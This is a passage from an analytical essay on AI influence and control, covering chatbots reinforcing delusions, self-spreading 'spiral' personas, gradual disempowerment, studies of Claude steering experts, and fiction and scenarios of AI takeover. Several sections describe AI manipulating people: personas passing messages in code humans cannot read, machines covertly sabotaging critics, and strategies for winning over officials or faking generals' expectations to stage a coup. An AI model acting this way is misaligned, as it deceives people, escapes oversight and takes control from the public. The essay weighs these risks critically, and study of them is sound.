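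How chatbots respond to delusions is better established. Elaine Shen and colleagues found that every version of ChatGPT they tested gave some inappropriate answers to psychotic messages, at a rate they considered unacceptable for a health product (summarised in Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*). *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations. The chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs, according to *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 delusional users into a test and found that newer chatbots still behave in some of the same ways.

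There is therefore fairly good evidence that chatbots deepen delusions, but the evidence that they cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well consists of a few cases. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, a psychiatrist explains that psychosis often begins when a trigger, such as a drug or a bereavement, meets an existing vulnerability. A chatbot could be one more trigger, but to find out, researchers would have to follow people at high risk and compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who use chatbots less.

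### The spiral

Harari's prediction about sacred texts came true in a small way in 2025. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) went through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and described a pattern that took off that April, mostly with GPT-4o. A user announces that an AI has "awakened". The AI has a name, writes in a mystical style and often brings up spirals. The two form a "dyad", often a romantic one, and the user starts posting on the AI's behalf.

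Many dyads then spread "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which contain enough text to recreate a particular persona later. About half the seeds that Lopez tried on a newer model worked. Dyads also founded online communities and shared a loose quasi-religion called Spiralism, which the AIs seem to have largely written. By July, some people were pasting in the AI's comments instead of writing their own. In one exchange, two personas switched to a code that is easy for computers to read but hard for people, and their users kept passing the messages along.

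Lopez calls the personas parasites because they get people to help them spread and usually harm those people by encouraging false beliefs. Most users were not psychotic, and some seemed to benefit. The people most often affected took psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, brain injury or neurodivergent condition, or were interested in mysticism.

These are one person's observations of public posts. Lopez was looking for the pattern, didn't count cases systematically, and had no comparison group, so the list of risk factors is a set of impressions. A commenter on the post objected to the word "parasite", arguing that people who post an AI's messages because they believe a sentient being needs their help are showing misguided kindness. The commenter added that Christianity could be made to sound just as sinister by describing how the Bible gets people to copy it. Lopez replied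 that a parasite can harm a willing host, and that the AIs had flattered people into feeling important.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, considers what the comparison predicts. If the personas pass from user to user, they should survive the loss of the model they started on. Lopez saw interest decline noticeably in August 2025, after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and thought the withdrawal was the likely cause. Users had also been upset to find that strangers had received the same "private" revelations. Both observations suggest that most people picked up the spiral from one model rather than from each other, though the seeds show that some copying happened.

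GPT-4o's admirers, including many outside these communities, protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

### Why it doesn't spread to everyone

Someone who believes a machine is alive and pastes in messages for it that he can't read looks more like the zombie of the stories than anyone in the earlier experiments did. Several of the five claims in the zombie image seem to fit him at once. But he usually knows what he is doing and approves of it, and Lopez found that people often recovered as soon as the AI told them a lie that was too blatant.

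This route to control also requires many hours of conversation about personal matters, which most people don't have with a chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That was over a million people, enough to cause a scandal or support a lucrative business, but a chatbot that controlled all of them would still not control the other 99.85% of users.

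Nor can a company simply make its chatbot more lovable. In the British trial, appeal and attachment peaked at moderate friendliness, and the warmest model put people off. (The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to the peak.)

The biggest obstacle is that these chatbots win devotion mostly by agreeing with people. They tell the mathematician that he is a genius and the mystic that she has powers, so their followers come to believe different things, each close to what that person already hoped was true. To control a population, a machine would have to get people to do things they didn't want to do, and would lose some of their affection each time. It is much easier to get people to help with something they already favour, as with the signatures in the petition experiment. GPT-4o's admirers likewise needed no persuading to campaign for its return.

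Milder attachment might still matter, because many more people have it. A third of the adults in the British trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and someone who regards an assistant as a friend may not check its advice on a loan. Even people who use AI mainly for work may spend less time with people who would contradict it. Zhao and colleagues had a group of ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. Those users became slightly less lonely than a group who stopped for only one day, and spent more time with other people. Some said they had gone back to asking people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI.

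## Handing decisions over to machines

The ChatGPT users who gave it up for two weeks could go back to asking other people for help, because other people still knew how to do those tasks. In this scenario, people eventually no longer know how. At first, they follow a machine's advice because it is good, not because anyone deceives them. Years later, they can no longer judge the advice, or nobody listens when they object. Either way, they can't take the decision back.

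A person can hand decisions over to a program through a series of reasonable steps, without being persuaded by it. Suppose a grocer lets a program order his stock. For the first year he checks every order, which takes ten minutes. He finds a mistake in about one order in a hundred, and each would have cost him £50. A check therefore saves him 50p on average, which is less than the ten minutes are worth to him, so he stops checking. But checking had also kept him in practice, and five years later he can't write the order himself. By then his wholesaler may accept only automated orders, and his bank may ask why he wants to overrule a program with a better record than his.

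### Rooms underground and folded hands

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is set long after people have handed the running of their lives over to a machine. They live alone in underground rooms, where the worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti hates having to travel to see her son Kuno, who has secretly climbed to the surface. Then the music develops odd noises, the bath water begins to smell, and beds stop appearing when people call for them. People complain to a committee, then get used to each fault. Each engineer understands only one part of the Machine, so nobody can repair it when it stops. People have lost the ability to live without the Machine, though the Machine never planned this.

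In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines work perfectly. Humanoid robots arrive in a small town and offer a free trial. Their basic rule is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm", and since most things people enjoy carry some risk, the robots gradually forbid them. They operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy. Underhill, who used to sell a rival make of robot, ends the story with nothing to do. He has seen what the humanoids do to unhappy people, so he assures them that he is happy.

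People can choose whether to accept the humanoids, but cannot send them away afterwards. Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), ends with the hero contented after the robots have altered his mind. Williamson meant this as a tragedy told by a brainwashed man, but he later said that about fifty newspaper reviewers had each read the ending differently.

### Twenty thousand tons of steel

Isaac Asimov described a subtler mechanism in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In 2052, four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the world, plan all production and have ended war and unemployment. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small faults. The steel industry has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine is producing too little. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. Its members hold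 important jobs, and he thinks they are disobeying the Machines to discredit them.

Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that this can't be the cause, because the Machines account for disobedience in their plans. Suppose a manager always makes 10% more steel than his Machine tells him to. If 110,000 tons are needed, the Machine tells him to make 100,000, and he produces the right amount by disobeying.

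Calvin concludes that the Machines intended the faults. The people who lost jobs or influence because of the faults had links to the Society. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being, but the Machines have widened this rule to protect humanity as a whole. They reason that humanity needs them, so they may do a little harm to the few people who threaten them. Nobody starves, and the victims end up in posts where they can't do much damage. When Byerley asks a Machine about the faults, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation".

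Planning around disobedience works only if the disobedience is predictable. A manager who tossed a coin each month to decide whether to make 10% too much or 10% too little would spoil the plan whatever the Machine's instructions were. Sidelining critics requires much less foresight. A scheduling program could do it by delaying their deliveries slightly more often than other people's.

Such sabotage would be hard to spot in any single case. Suppose an ordinary manager misses his target in 10% of months, and the program raises this to 25% for a critic. Over a year, the critic will miss about three targets. But about 11% of ordinary managers will also miss three or more through bad luck, so his boss could reasonably think he is just not very good. Ten critics together would miss about 30 targets instead of the expected 12, far too many to be luck. Byerley and Calvin also discover the pattern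 by looking at all the cases together. A society that wanted protection from this would need somebody with access to everyone's records and a reason to compare them.

### Is it manipulation if everybody gains?

The Machines don't change the critics' minds. They manipulate the people around the critics, who judge a colleague by results that a Machine has rigged. This is manipulation even if everyone benefits, because deceiving people to steer their choices doesn't have to leave anybody worse off. (The EU's ban, which requires significant harm, probably wouldn't cover them.)

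Whether benevolent manipulation is wrong is a separate question. Calvin defends the Machines by saying that humanity never controlled its own future anyway, because economic forces and the weather always determined it in the end. Her argument has some merit, but the Machines, unlike a drought, single out their critics. Removing them also removes the people most likely to notice if the planning goes wrong. Asimov can tell his readers that the Machines are right, but the people in the story would have to take it on trust.

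People sometimes agree to have information withheld from them for good reasons. A patient in a drug trial doesn't know whether she is taking the drug or a placebo, but she knows that she is in a trial, she can leave, and an independent committee has seen the plan. Byerley's citizens have none of these protections. The Machines keep their intentions secret to avoid anger and resistance, which suggests that they expect people would refuse if asked. That seems to me the strongest reason to think the Machines are doing wrong, because it is hard to claim to act for people while hiding from them the decision they would most want to make.

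### Drifting into dependence

The best-known nonfiction version of this scenario is in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. He wrote that people would drift into dependence on machines, without choosing to give them power or having it taken, because decisions made by machines would bring better results. Eventually the decisions would become too complicated for humans, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the passage widely known in a 2000 essay for *Wired*. One of the bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's, and he was troubled that he thought the argument had merit.

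Kaczynski describes a believable path, but he treats depending on a system as the same as having no say in it. Switching off a country's electricity grid would kill people, yet governments still regulate the grid, engineers replace it piece by piece, and customers argue about the price. His conclusion follows only if nobody understands the machines' decisions well enough to change parts of them.

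In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a machine that is far cleverer than people and really does act in their interests. People let it choose their dinner, job, partner and vote. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of an adult, and to the "happy slaves" that American slave owners described to defend slavery. In this scenario, people could either decide for themselves and do worse, or obey the machine and lose their freedom.

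Krook assumes both that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy and that it will become "illogical" for people to make their own decisions if the outcomes are worse. These assumptions conflict, because if autonomy matters that much, it is logical to choose one's own dinner even if the choice is worse. Krook could repair the argument by saying that people give up autonomy little by little without noticing how much they have lost, but the argument would then depend on their failing to notice. His comparison with slavery is also weak, because owners held slaves by force. Frederick Douglass, whom Krook quotes, was saying that slaves were unhappy, not that their happiness didn't count.

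Conservatorship is a more useful comparison because it shows that people can lose the authority to make their own decisions while still having the skill to make them. The singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. During that time she released albums and performed for years in Las Vegas, while other people controlled her money and much of her life. She regained control because a judge had the power to end the arrangement. People who handed their decisions to a machine would need some equivalent authority that could end theirs.

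### When nobody needs people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole institutions. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control over institutions because they depend less and less on human work and judgement. It can happen without a machine that seeks power and without anyone believing anything false.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the institutions depend on them. Wages are equivalent to about 60% of the US economy and consumer spending to about 70%, so companies mostly pay people to make things that people want. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep them reasonably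 content.

If AI does the work more cheaply, this second kind of influence weakens. A strike by bus drivers has no effect if the buses drive themselves. People without wages also have less to spend, so companies do less to meet their wants. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others, since a company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to influence anything important, and possibly with their extinction. In the milder version, people stay rich and comfortable but have little say in decisions.

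Competition shifts decisions to machines even if most managers dislike it. Suppose two companies of equal size differ only in that one has people review its software's decisions. The company with reviewers grows by 5% a year and its rival by 10%. After 20 years, the rival is two and a half times as large, and the share of their combined business that people review has fallen from 50% to 28%, though neither company changed its policy. If the reviewers caught enough expensive mistakes, their company would grow faster instead. A law that required both companies to have reviewers would remove the rival's advantage, at least until a foreign company without reviewers entered the market.

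Some critics doubt that institutions will stop needing people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that supervising AI will become a larger part of human work. Their argument is about organisations and laws, which still change slowly even though software has improved very quickly since then.

Another objection is that if everyone had an AI assistant that really served its user, the assistants could warn people that they were losing influence and suggest what to do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI obey its owner isn't enough, because the pressure comes from competition between the owners. A warning is of little use to a manager whose company will fail if she acts on it. I think this reply holds for people acting alone but is weaker when they can act together, because voters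 who all receive the same warning can pass a law, provided they receive it while their votes still count.

People also don't always lose their influence when nobody needs their work. Pensioners produce little, yet governments court them because they vote. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Many of their governments are unaccountable, but Norway remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found oil in 1969. This suggests the outcome depends a good deal on what a country does before the money arrives.

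### What people ask Claude to decide

The grocer's kind of dependence would build up over years, but researchers have so far measured mostly single conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not really his own, or his actions conflict with his values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so they measured each conversation's potential to disempower the person. One version of Claude removed irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and another graded the rest.

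| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For actions, "mild" covers questions such as whether to send a message now. "Severe" means the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. In one pattern, people had Claude write all their romantic messages, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before replying, then returned immediately for the next message. A few users called Claude "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

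Anthropic describes these people as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement, with Claude mostly going along rather than pushing them. Users rated such conversations more favourably than usual. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's words or moral judgements against their own values, and some users wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". People who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave good ratings. A company that trains its models on immediate approval could therefore encourage this kind of dependence by accident.

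Signs that people had taken actions they regretted appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true figure is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say that they regret following its advice. Claude's grades, on a four-level scale, were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

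The study counted conversations rather than people, so it can't show whether anyone handed over more of their decisions over time. Delegation itself is common. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that researchers studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that more than half involved delegating consequential tasks. But someone can delegate an important task and still make the important decisions.

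### A coin toss that settled the analysis

Professionals who use AI usually assume that they still make the judgment calls. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this assumption as the AI writing the code and running the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read unclear evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested it in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts who specialise in working out causes from data.

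Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs. They had to work out whether an advice service for farmers had raised productivity, and whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend or close it. This involved four choices with no right answer, such as whether to measure productivity as crops per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option Claude would favour. Claude had secret instructions to make an honest case for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

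In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the option Claude favoured, compared with the 50% expected if Claude had no influence. When Claude disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of Claude's arguments, but only 15% mentioned Claude. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than Claude's. None of them guessed that Claude's preferences had been assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study.

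Claude's assigned view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, the coin tosses were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The choice of how to measure something may already determine what is done about it.

In some ways, these results are less alarming than they look. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who went along with Claude lost little and saved time. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. The researchers told Claude to take sides, which a normal assistant wouldn't do so consistently. They also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Relying on Claude may even have improved the work. According to the Chinese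 technology site IT Home, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the work without AI took longer. But only eleven people worked without AI, apparently by choice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In another way, the experiment understates the problem, because the coin tosses pushed analysts in different directions, whereas a commercial model pushes everyone the same way. Without assigned preferences, Claude picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If 1,000 analysts each had an 86% chance of following Claude on each of four separate choices, about 550 would match it on all four, compared with about 60 if they tossed coins. Analysts working alone wouldn't choose at random either, so the real increase would be smaller. Someone comparing the reports might take the agreement of hundreds of experts as strong evidence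 that they were right.

By the definitions used here, Claude's conduct falls between persuasion and manipulation. It gave honest reasons that the analysts could inspect, but it rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. The analysts seldom asked, and in 39% of the decisions they neither took a position nor requested alternatives. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests giving the assistant standing instructions to point out each such choice and argue for the other option. That would help people who want to decide but don't notice there is a decision to make.

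### Skills that fade

The scenario also requires that people become unable to disagree. The best evidence concerns people who are still learning. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to use a software library that was new to them. A random half had an AI assistant. They scored about 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others, and didn't finish significantly sooner. People who asked the AI to explain things did better than people who had it write the code.

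Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something similar with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary one solved 48% more of the practice problems but then did 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The loss therefore depended on the software's design, which a school could choose.

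There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. Researchers in Poland studied 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the doctors were doing more examinations than before, so tiredness or a change in the patients might explain some of the fall. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a different effect in breast screening, where the most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. They seem to have looked less carefully where the aid had marked nothing, which doesn't necessarily mean they had lost any skill.

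All these studies lasted between an hour and a few months. They show that people learn less when a machine does the work, and that some skills probably fade. None shows that people can't get a skill back.

### Doctors, maps and guardians

Most reliance on other people and on tools is harmless. Sharma and colleagues point out that a patient who follows her doctor's advice isn't disempowered if the doctor is doing what she would want, and that a driver who uses GPS loses nothing important by being unable to navigate by the stars. The patient is protected partly because she sets the aim, such as walking without pain, and relies on the doctor only for how to achieve it. She can also get a second opinion, and the doctor can lose his licence. The driver notices within minutes if the map is wrong. Someone who takes an AI's advice on whether to leave her husband has much less protection, because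 she may never find out what would have happened otherwise, and because the question is partly about what she wants.

How much the machine does also matters. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisers, distinguishes between consulting an adviser, letting it draft a message for the user to review, and letting it act. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. An obedient car stops at once, even on a motorway. A more helpful one waits for a safe place, and a third, more helpful still, infers that the passenger needs a toilet and finds one. The last car stops at a gym without being told to, because it infers that the passenger needs exercise. Each car predicts its passenger's interests better than the one before, but only the last takes over the choice of where to go.

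Delegation can also make people freer. A blind man whose phone reads his letters aloud no longer needs to show them to a neighbour. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may learn from a chatbot that her landlord can't evict her, and so refuse to leave. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of things we can do without thinking about them. Someone freed from thinking about tax forms can think about something else. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction, so in this case knowledge made delegation more useful. The farming study is a reason not to rely too much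 on the division between "what" and "how", but it probably works well enough for most software.

A society's ability to take a decision back from machines depends less on whether each person has kept the necessary skills than on whether anyone has. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s, since ships had GPS. It resumed the training in 2015 out of concern that an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. This was easy because there were still textbooks, and merchant navy officers had never stopped learning the method. The grocer could take ordering back as long as one shop in the street still wrote its own orders and the wholesaler still had to accept them.

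## From influence over individuals to control of a society

In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the Moon is a penal colony, and one computer runs most of its machinery because that is cheaper than having several. Mannie, a technician, discovers that the computer has become conscious, names it Mike and befriends it. Mike calculates that the colony's grain exports to Earth will cause food riots in seven years and cannibalism in nine. Mannie and two friends ask what chance they would have of overthrowing the authorities, and Mike says one in seven.

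The conspirators try it anyway. Mike protects their telephone calls, keeps their records, and plays an invented leader called Adam Selene. He impersonates the colony's governor in messages to Earth, which buys the rebels time, and he "helps" with the election that puts them in office. Later they give Selene a hero's death, so the public never learns that he didn't exist.

Most of the three million colonists already resent the authorities, so Mike doesn't have to change many minds. He adds control of the telephones, secrecy, and a way for people who want the same thing to act together. The critic Algis Budrys suspected that Mike was also manipulating the conspirators to improve his own position. Readers can't settle this from the novel, because Mannie, who narrates it, trusts Mike.

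Governments routinely rule people who dislike them. Officials and police carry out orders, and most citizens obey partly because they expect everyone else to. Controlling a society therefore requires changing far fewer minds than the picture of a zombified society suggests, but the right people's minds have to change in the same direction at about the same time.

### A few people in key posts

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2018 that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being powerful enough to dominate the world, and that skill at social manipulation might be sufficient. The AI could, for example, find the few people whose decisions bind everyone else, work out what each wants, win them over, and have them use their powers before anyone stops them.

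*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* takes the AI's point of view and recommends backing several ambitious people at once and dropping those who make no progress. It predicts that the heads of AI companies will be the first targets. They already tend to believe that AI will turn out well, their models write code that runs almost everywhere and could hide spyware, and their chatbots talk to nearly a billion people.

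A crude trick on one person can sometimes affect a whole society. Musulan and colleagues count attacks on private networks as manipulation on the scale of a society, because one deceived employee can expose information about millions of people. In 2016, Russian hackers used a fake security warning to get the emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and the leaks troubled the campaign until election day. In a July 2026 test, an AI put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project, a role few people think of as powerful.

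The plan would most likely fail because someone reported it. Suppose an AI approaches ten officials and needs three of them. Each has a 30% chance of agreeing, and each one who refuses has a 20% chance of reporting the approach. The chance that at least three agree is about 62%, but the chance that at least three agree and nobody reports it is only about 16%. An AI could improve its odds by making the approach look like ordinary advice, so that officials see nothing to report. That would be easiest with officials who already consult it every day.

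The best objection is that the power of a position depends on other people's willingness to obey whoever holds it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An AI that had persuaded every board member to dismiss Altman would still have failed to remove him. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a more general version of this objection from a friend of its author: many able people already compete for power and react when something strange happens, whereas a computer can be hacked suddenly.

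The post replies that revolutions happen anyway, and that an AI could wait for a crisis. That is fair, but a crisis also makes rivals more wary. The objection will weaken if institutions need fewer people, as predicted in the gradual disempowerment argument.

### What the other generals will do

Whether people obey depends on what they expect others to do, and a machine might change those expectations without changing what anybody wants. Linch gives the example of making each general believe that all the others support a coup.

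Suppose each of ten generals would join a coup only if at least five others did. Each expects the rest to stay loyal, so nobody moves. An AI then tells six of them, separately, that five colleagues have agreed to join. All six act, which makes the AI's false claim true before anyone can check it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that whether a coup succeeds generally depends on expectations like these, which is why plotters are so keen to seize the radio station.

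The plan depends on the generals not checking with each other first. In February 1981, Spanish officers took the parliament hostage and sent tanks into the streets of Valencia, and some of the plotters claimed that King Juan Carlos was behind them. The king telephoned the regional commanders that night to deny it and appeared on television in uniform. The coup had collapsed by the next day. Heinlein's Mike could have intercepted those calls and spoken to the commanders in the king's voice. A real AI can imitate a voice, but it would also need a way to intercept the calls.

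Once everyone knows that voices can be faked, generals may be less likely to fall for this trick. An officer who can't trust the telephone will probably wait until he can meet his colleagues in person, and delay usually helps the existing government. But the same distrust would have hurt the king, because viewers might have taken his broadcast for a fake.

The effect of a lie on a large crowd is hard to predict. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot without any encouragement, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who was waiting for one rioter decides to wait for two, only the first person riots. The two crowds are so alike that no one could tell them apart with an opinion poll. An AI that talked privately with most of a population might learn people's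 thresholds for joining in better than any secret police force has. It would still have to track changes in those thresholds, which a thunderstorm or a rumour could alter within an hour.

### Camps that stop listening

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, described technologies he called "persuasion tools", including software that tests political messages, feeds that choose people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and tell the user what to say next. He expected political and religious movements to use these tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. He also expected many members to use them willingly, to strengthen beliefs they already held.

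A movement might begin by offering its members an assistant that shares their outlook. Members would ask it about the news, and it would explain why the other side's reports are wrong. After a few years, they would no longer trust outsiders enough to be persuaded by them, and whoever controlled the assistant would have a loyal following.

The movement could grow considerably by keeping more of its members, even if it got no better at converting people. Suppose it recruits 10,000 people a year and 10% of its members leave each year. Its membership will settle at 100,000, where departures equal arrivals. If the assistant halves the rate of leaving to 5%, membership will eventually settle at 200,000. Keeping members suits chatbots, which have so far proved good at encouraging people in what they already favour.

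The hard part for a movement is keeping its members away from everyone else. They have colleagues and relatives outside it, and they pay the same prices as their neighbours whatever the assistant tells them about inflation. Changing people's social media feeds for a few months has had only modest effects on how they feel about the other party. AI can also draw people out of a closed set of beliefs. Conversations with GPT-4 weakened volunteers' belief in conspiracy theories, but a committed member may never start such a conversation.

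Splitting a society, even if it worked, would not be the same as controlling it, because each camp would obey its own leaders and the leaders would obstruct each other. Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve gradually, and defences to improve with them. He thought there was about a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment (getting AI to do what people want). He worried mainly that a society unable to agree on facts would handle other dangers badly, including those from AI. A determined minority can also take over a divided society more easily, because the minority's opponents won't cooperate with each other.

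### One assistant for most people

The remaining route requires the opposite conditions, with people in every camp using the same assistant. Its owner would have to make it favour one side by changing its instructions or training. Changing the instructions is easy, as the Grok episode showed, but the owner would also have to avoid being caught and keep the assistant's users. Enough of those users would then have to vote, buy or lobby differently for the owner to gain something worth having.

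The main difficulty for a chatbot's owner who wants to influence political opinion is that users rarely bring up political topics. On the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built for their experiment on stealth persuasion, 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion, 0.3% immigration and 0.7% the war in Iran, while 4.5% were everyday questions about money and work. An owner would get many more chances to influence what people think about pensions than what they think about abortion. Even basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

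When people do discuss the subject, hidden steering works better. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid users to talk about social media with the chatbot. Some users got a version instructed to present social media favourably, and the others got a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the later eight-week campaign. After three weeks, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained.

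An owner who wants a larger effect has to argue more often or more forcefully, and users notice. The open argument about basic income had ten times the effect of the stealth campaign, and it raised people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them about twelve times as much (1.55 standard deviations against 0.13). Two data points are too few to show how suspicion changes with influence, and people rated the open argument straight after it but the stealth campaign after weeks of ordinary use. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that a company can increase the influence without also increasing the suspicion.

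The owner's best reply would be to leave things out, as the restaurant assistant did, instead of arguing. Outsiders can do something similar by filling the web with material for assistants to find. Velez and colleagues think that steering through biased sources could have larger effects than the ones they measured, but they didn't test this.

### Fifty-four votes in a hundred thousand

A rough calculation shows how much more an owner could achieve than a campaign that has to approach voters itself. In the earlier example, the campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 voters and gets 1,700 replies (1.7%). If 15% of those who reply, or 255 people, stay for a proper conversation, and each conversation has the full 21-point effect, the campaign gains about 54 votes, a shift of 0.05 percentage points among the voters it texted.

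If every voter used the same assistant, and its owner ran a stealth campaign as effective as the one on basic income, the owner would gain 1,000 votes in every 100,000, nearly twenty times as many. That campaign's 1-point effect already includes users who never heard the argument.

The reply rate matters, and estimates of it vary. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and received over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports a much higher figure from Vector Political, which sells the service. The company says that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But it also says it sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about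 one for every hundred texts. Both statements can be true if each person received several texts.

| Assumptions | Shift (points) | Votes gained among 10 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Texting: 0.9% reply, 15% stay | 0.03 | 2,800 |
| Texting: 1.7% reply, 15% stay | 0.05 | 5,400 |
| Texting: 10% reply, 20% stay | 0.42 | 42,000 |
| Steered assistant that 60% of voters use | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| Steered assistant that all voters use | 1 | 100,000 |

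The texting figures are probably too high, because they assume that every voter receives a text, that a chat by text message is as persuasive as the one in the experiment, and that the effect lasts until the election. The figures for the assistant are much less certain. The interval around the 1-point estimate includes zero, and the campaign may even have backfired. The three survey questions together gave clearer evidence of an effect, but a very small one.

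In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure for campaigns by a different method. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, at most 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. Chen and colleagues assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points per conversation and calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, a shift of 0.04 points.

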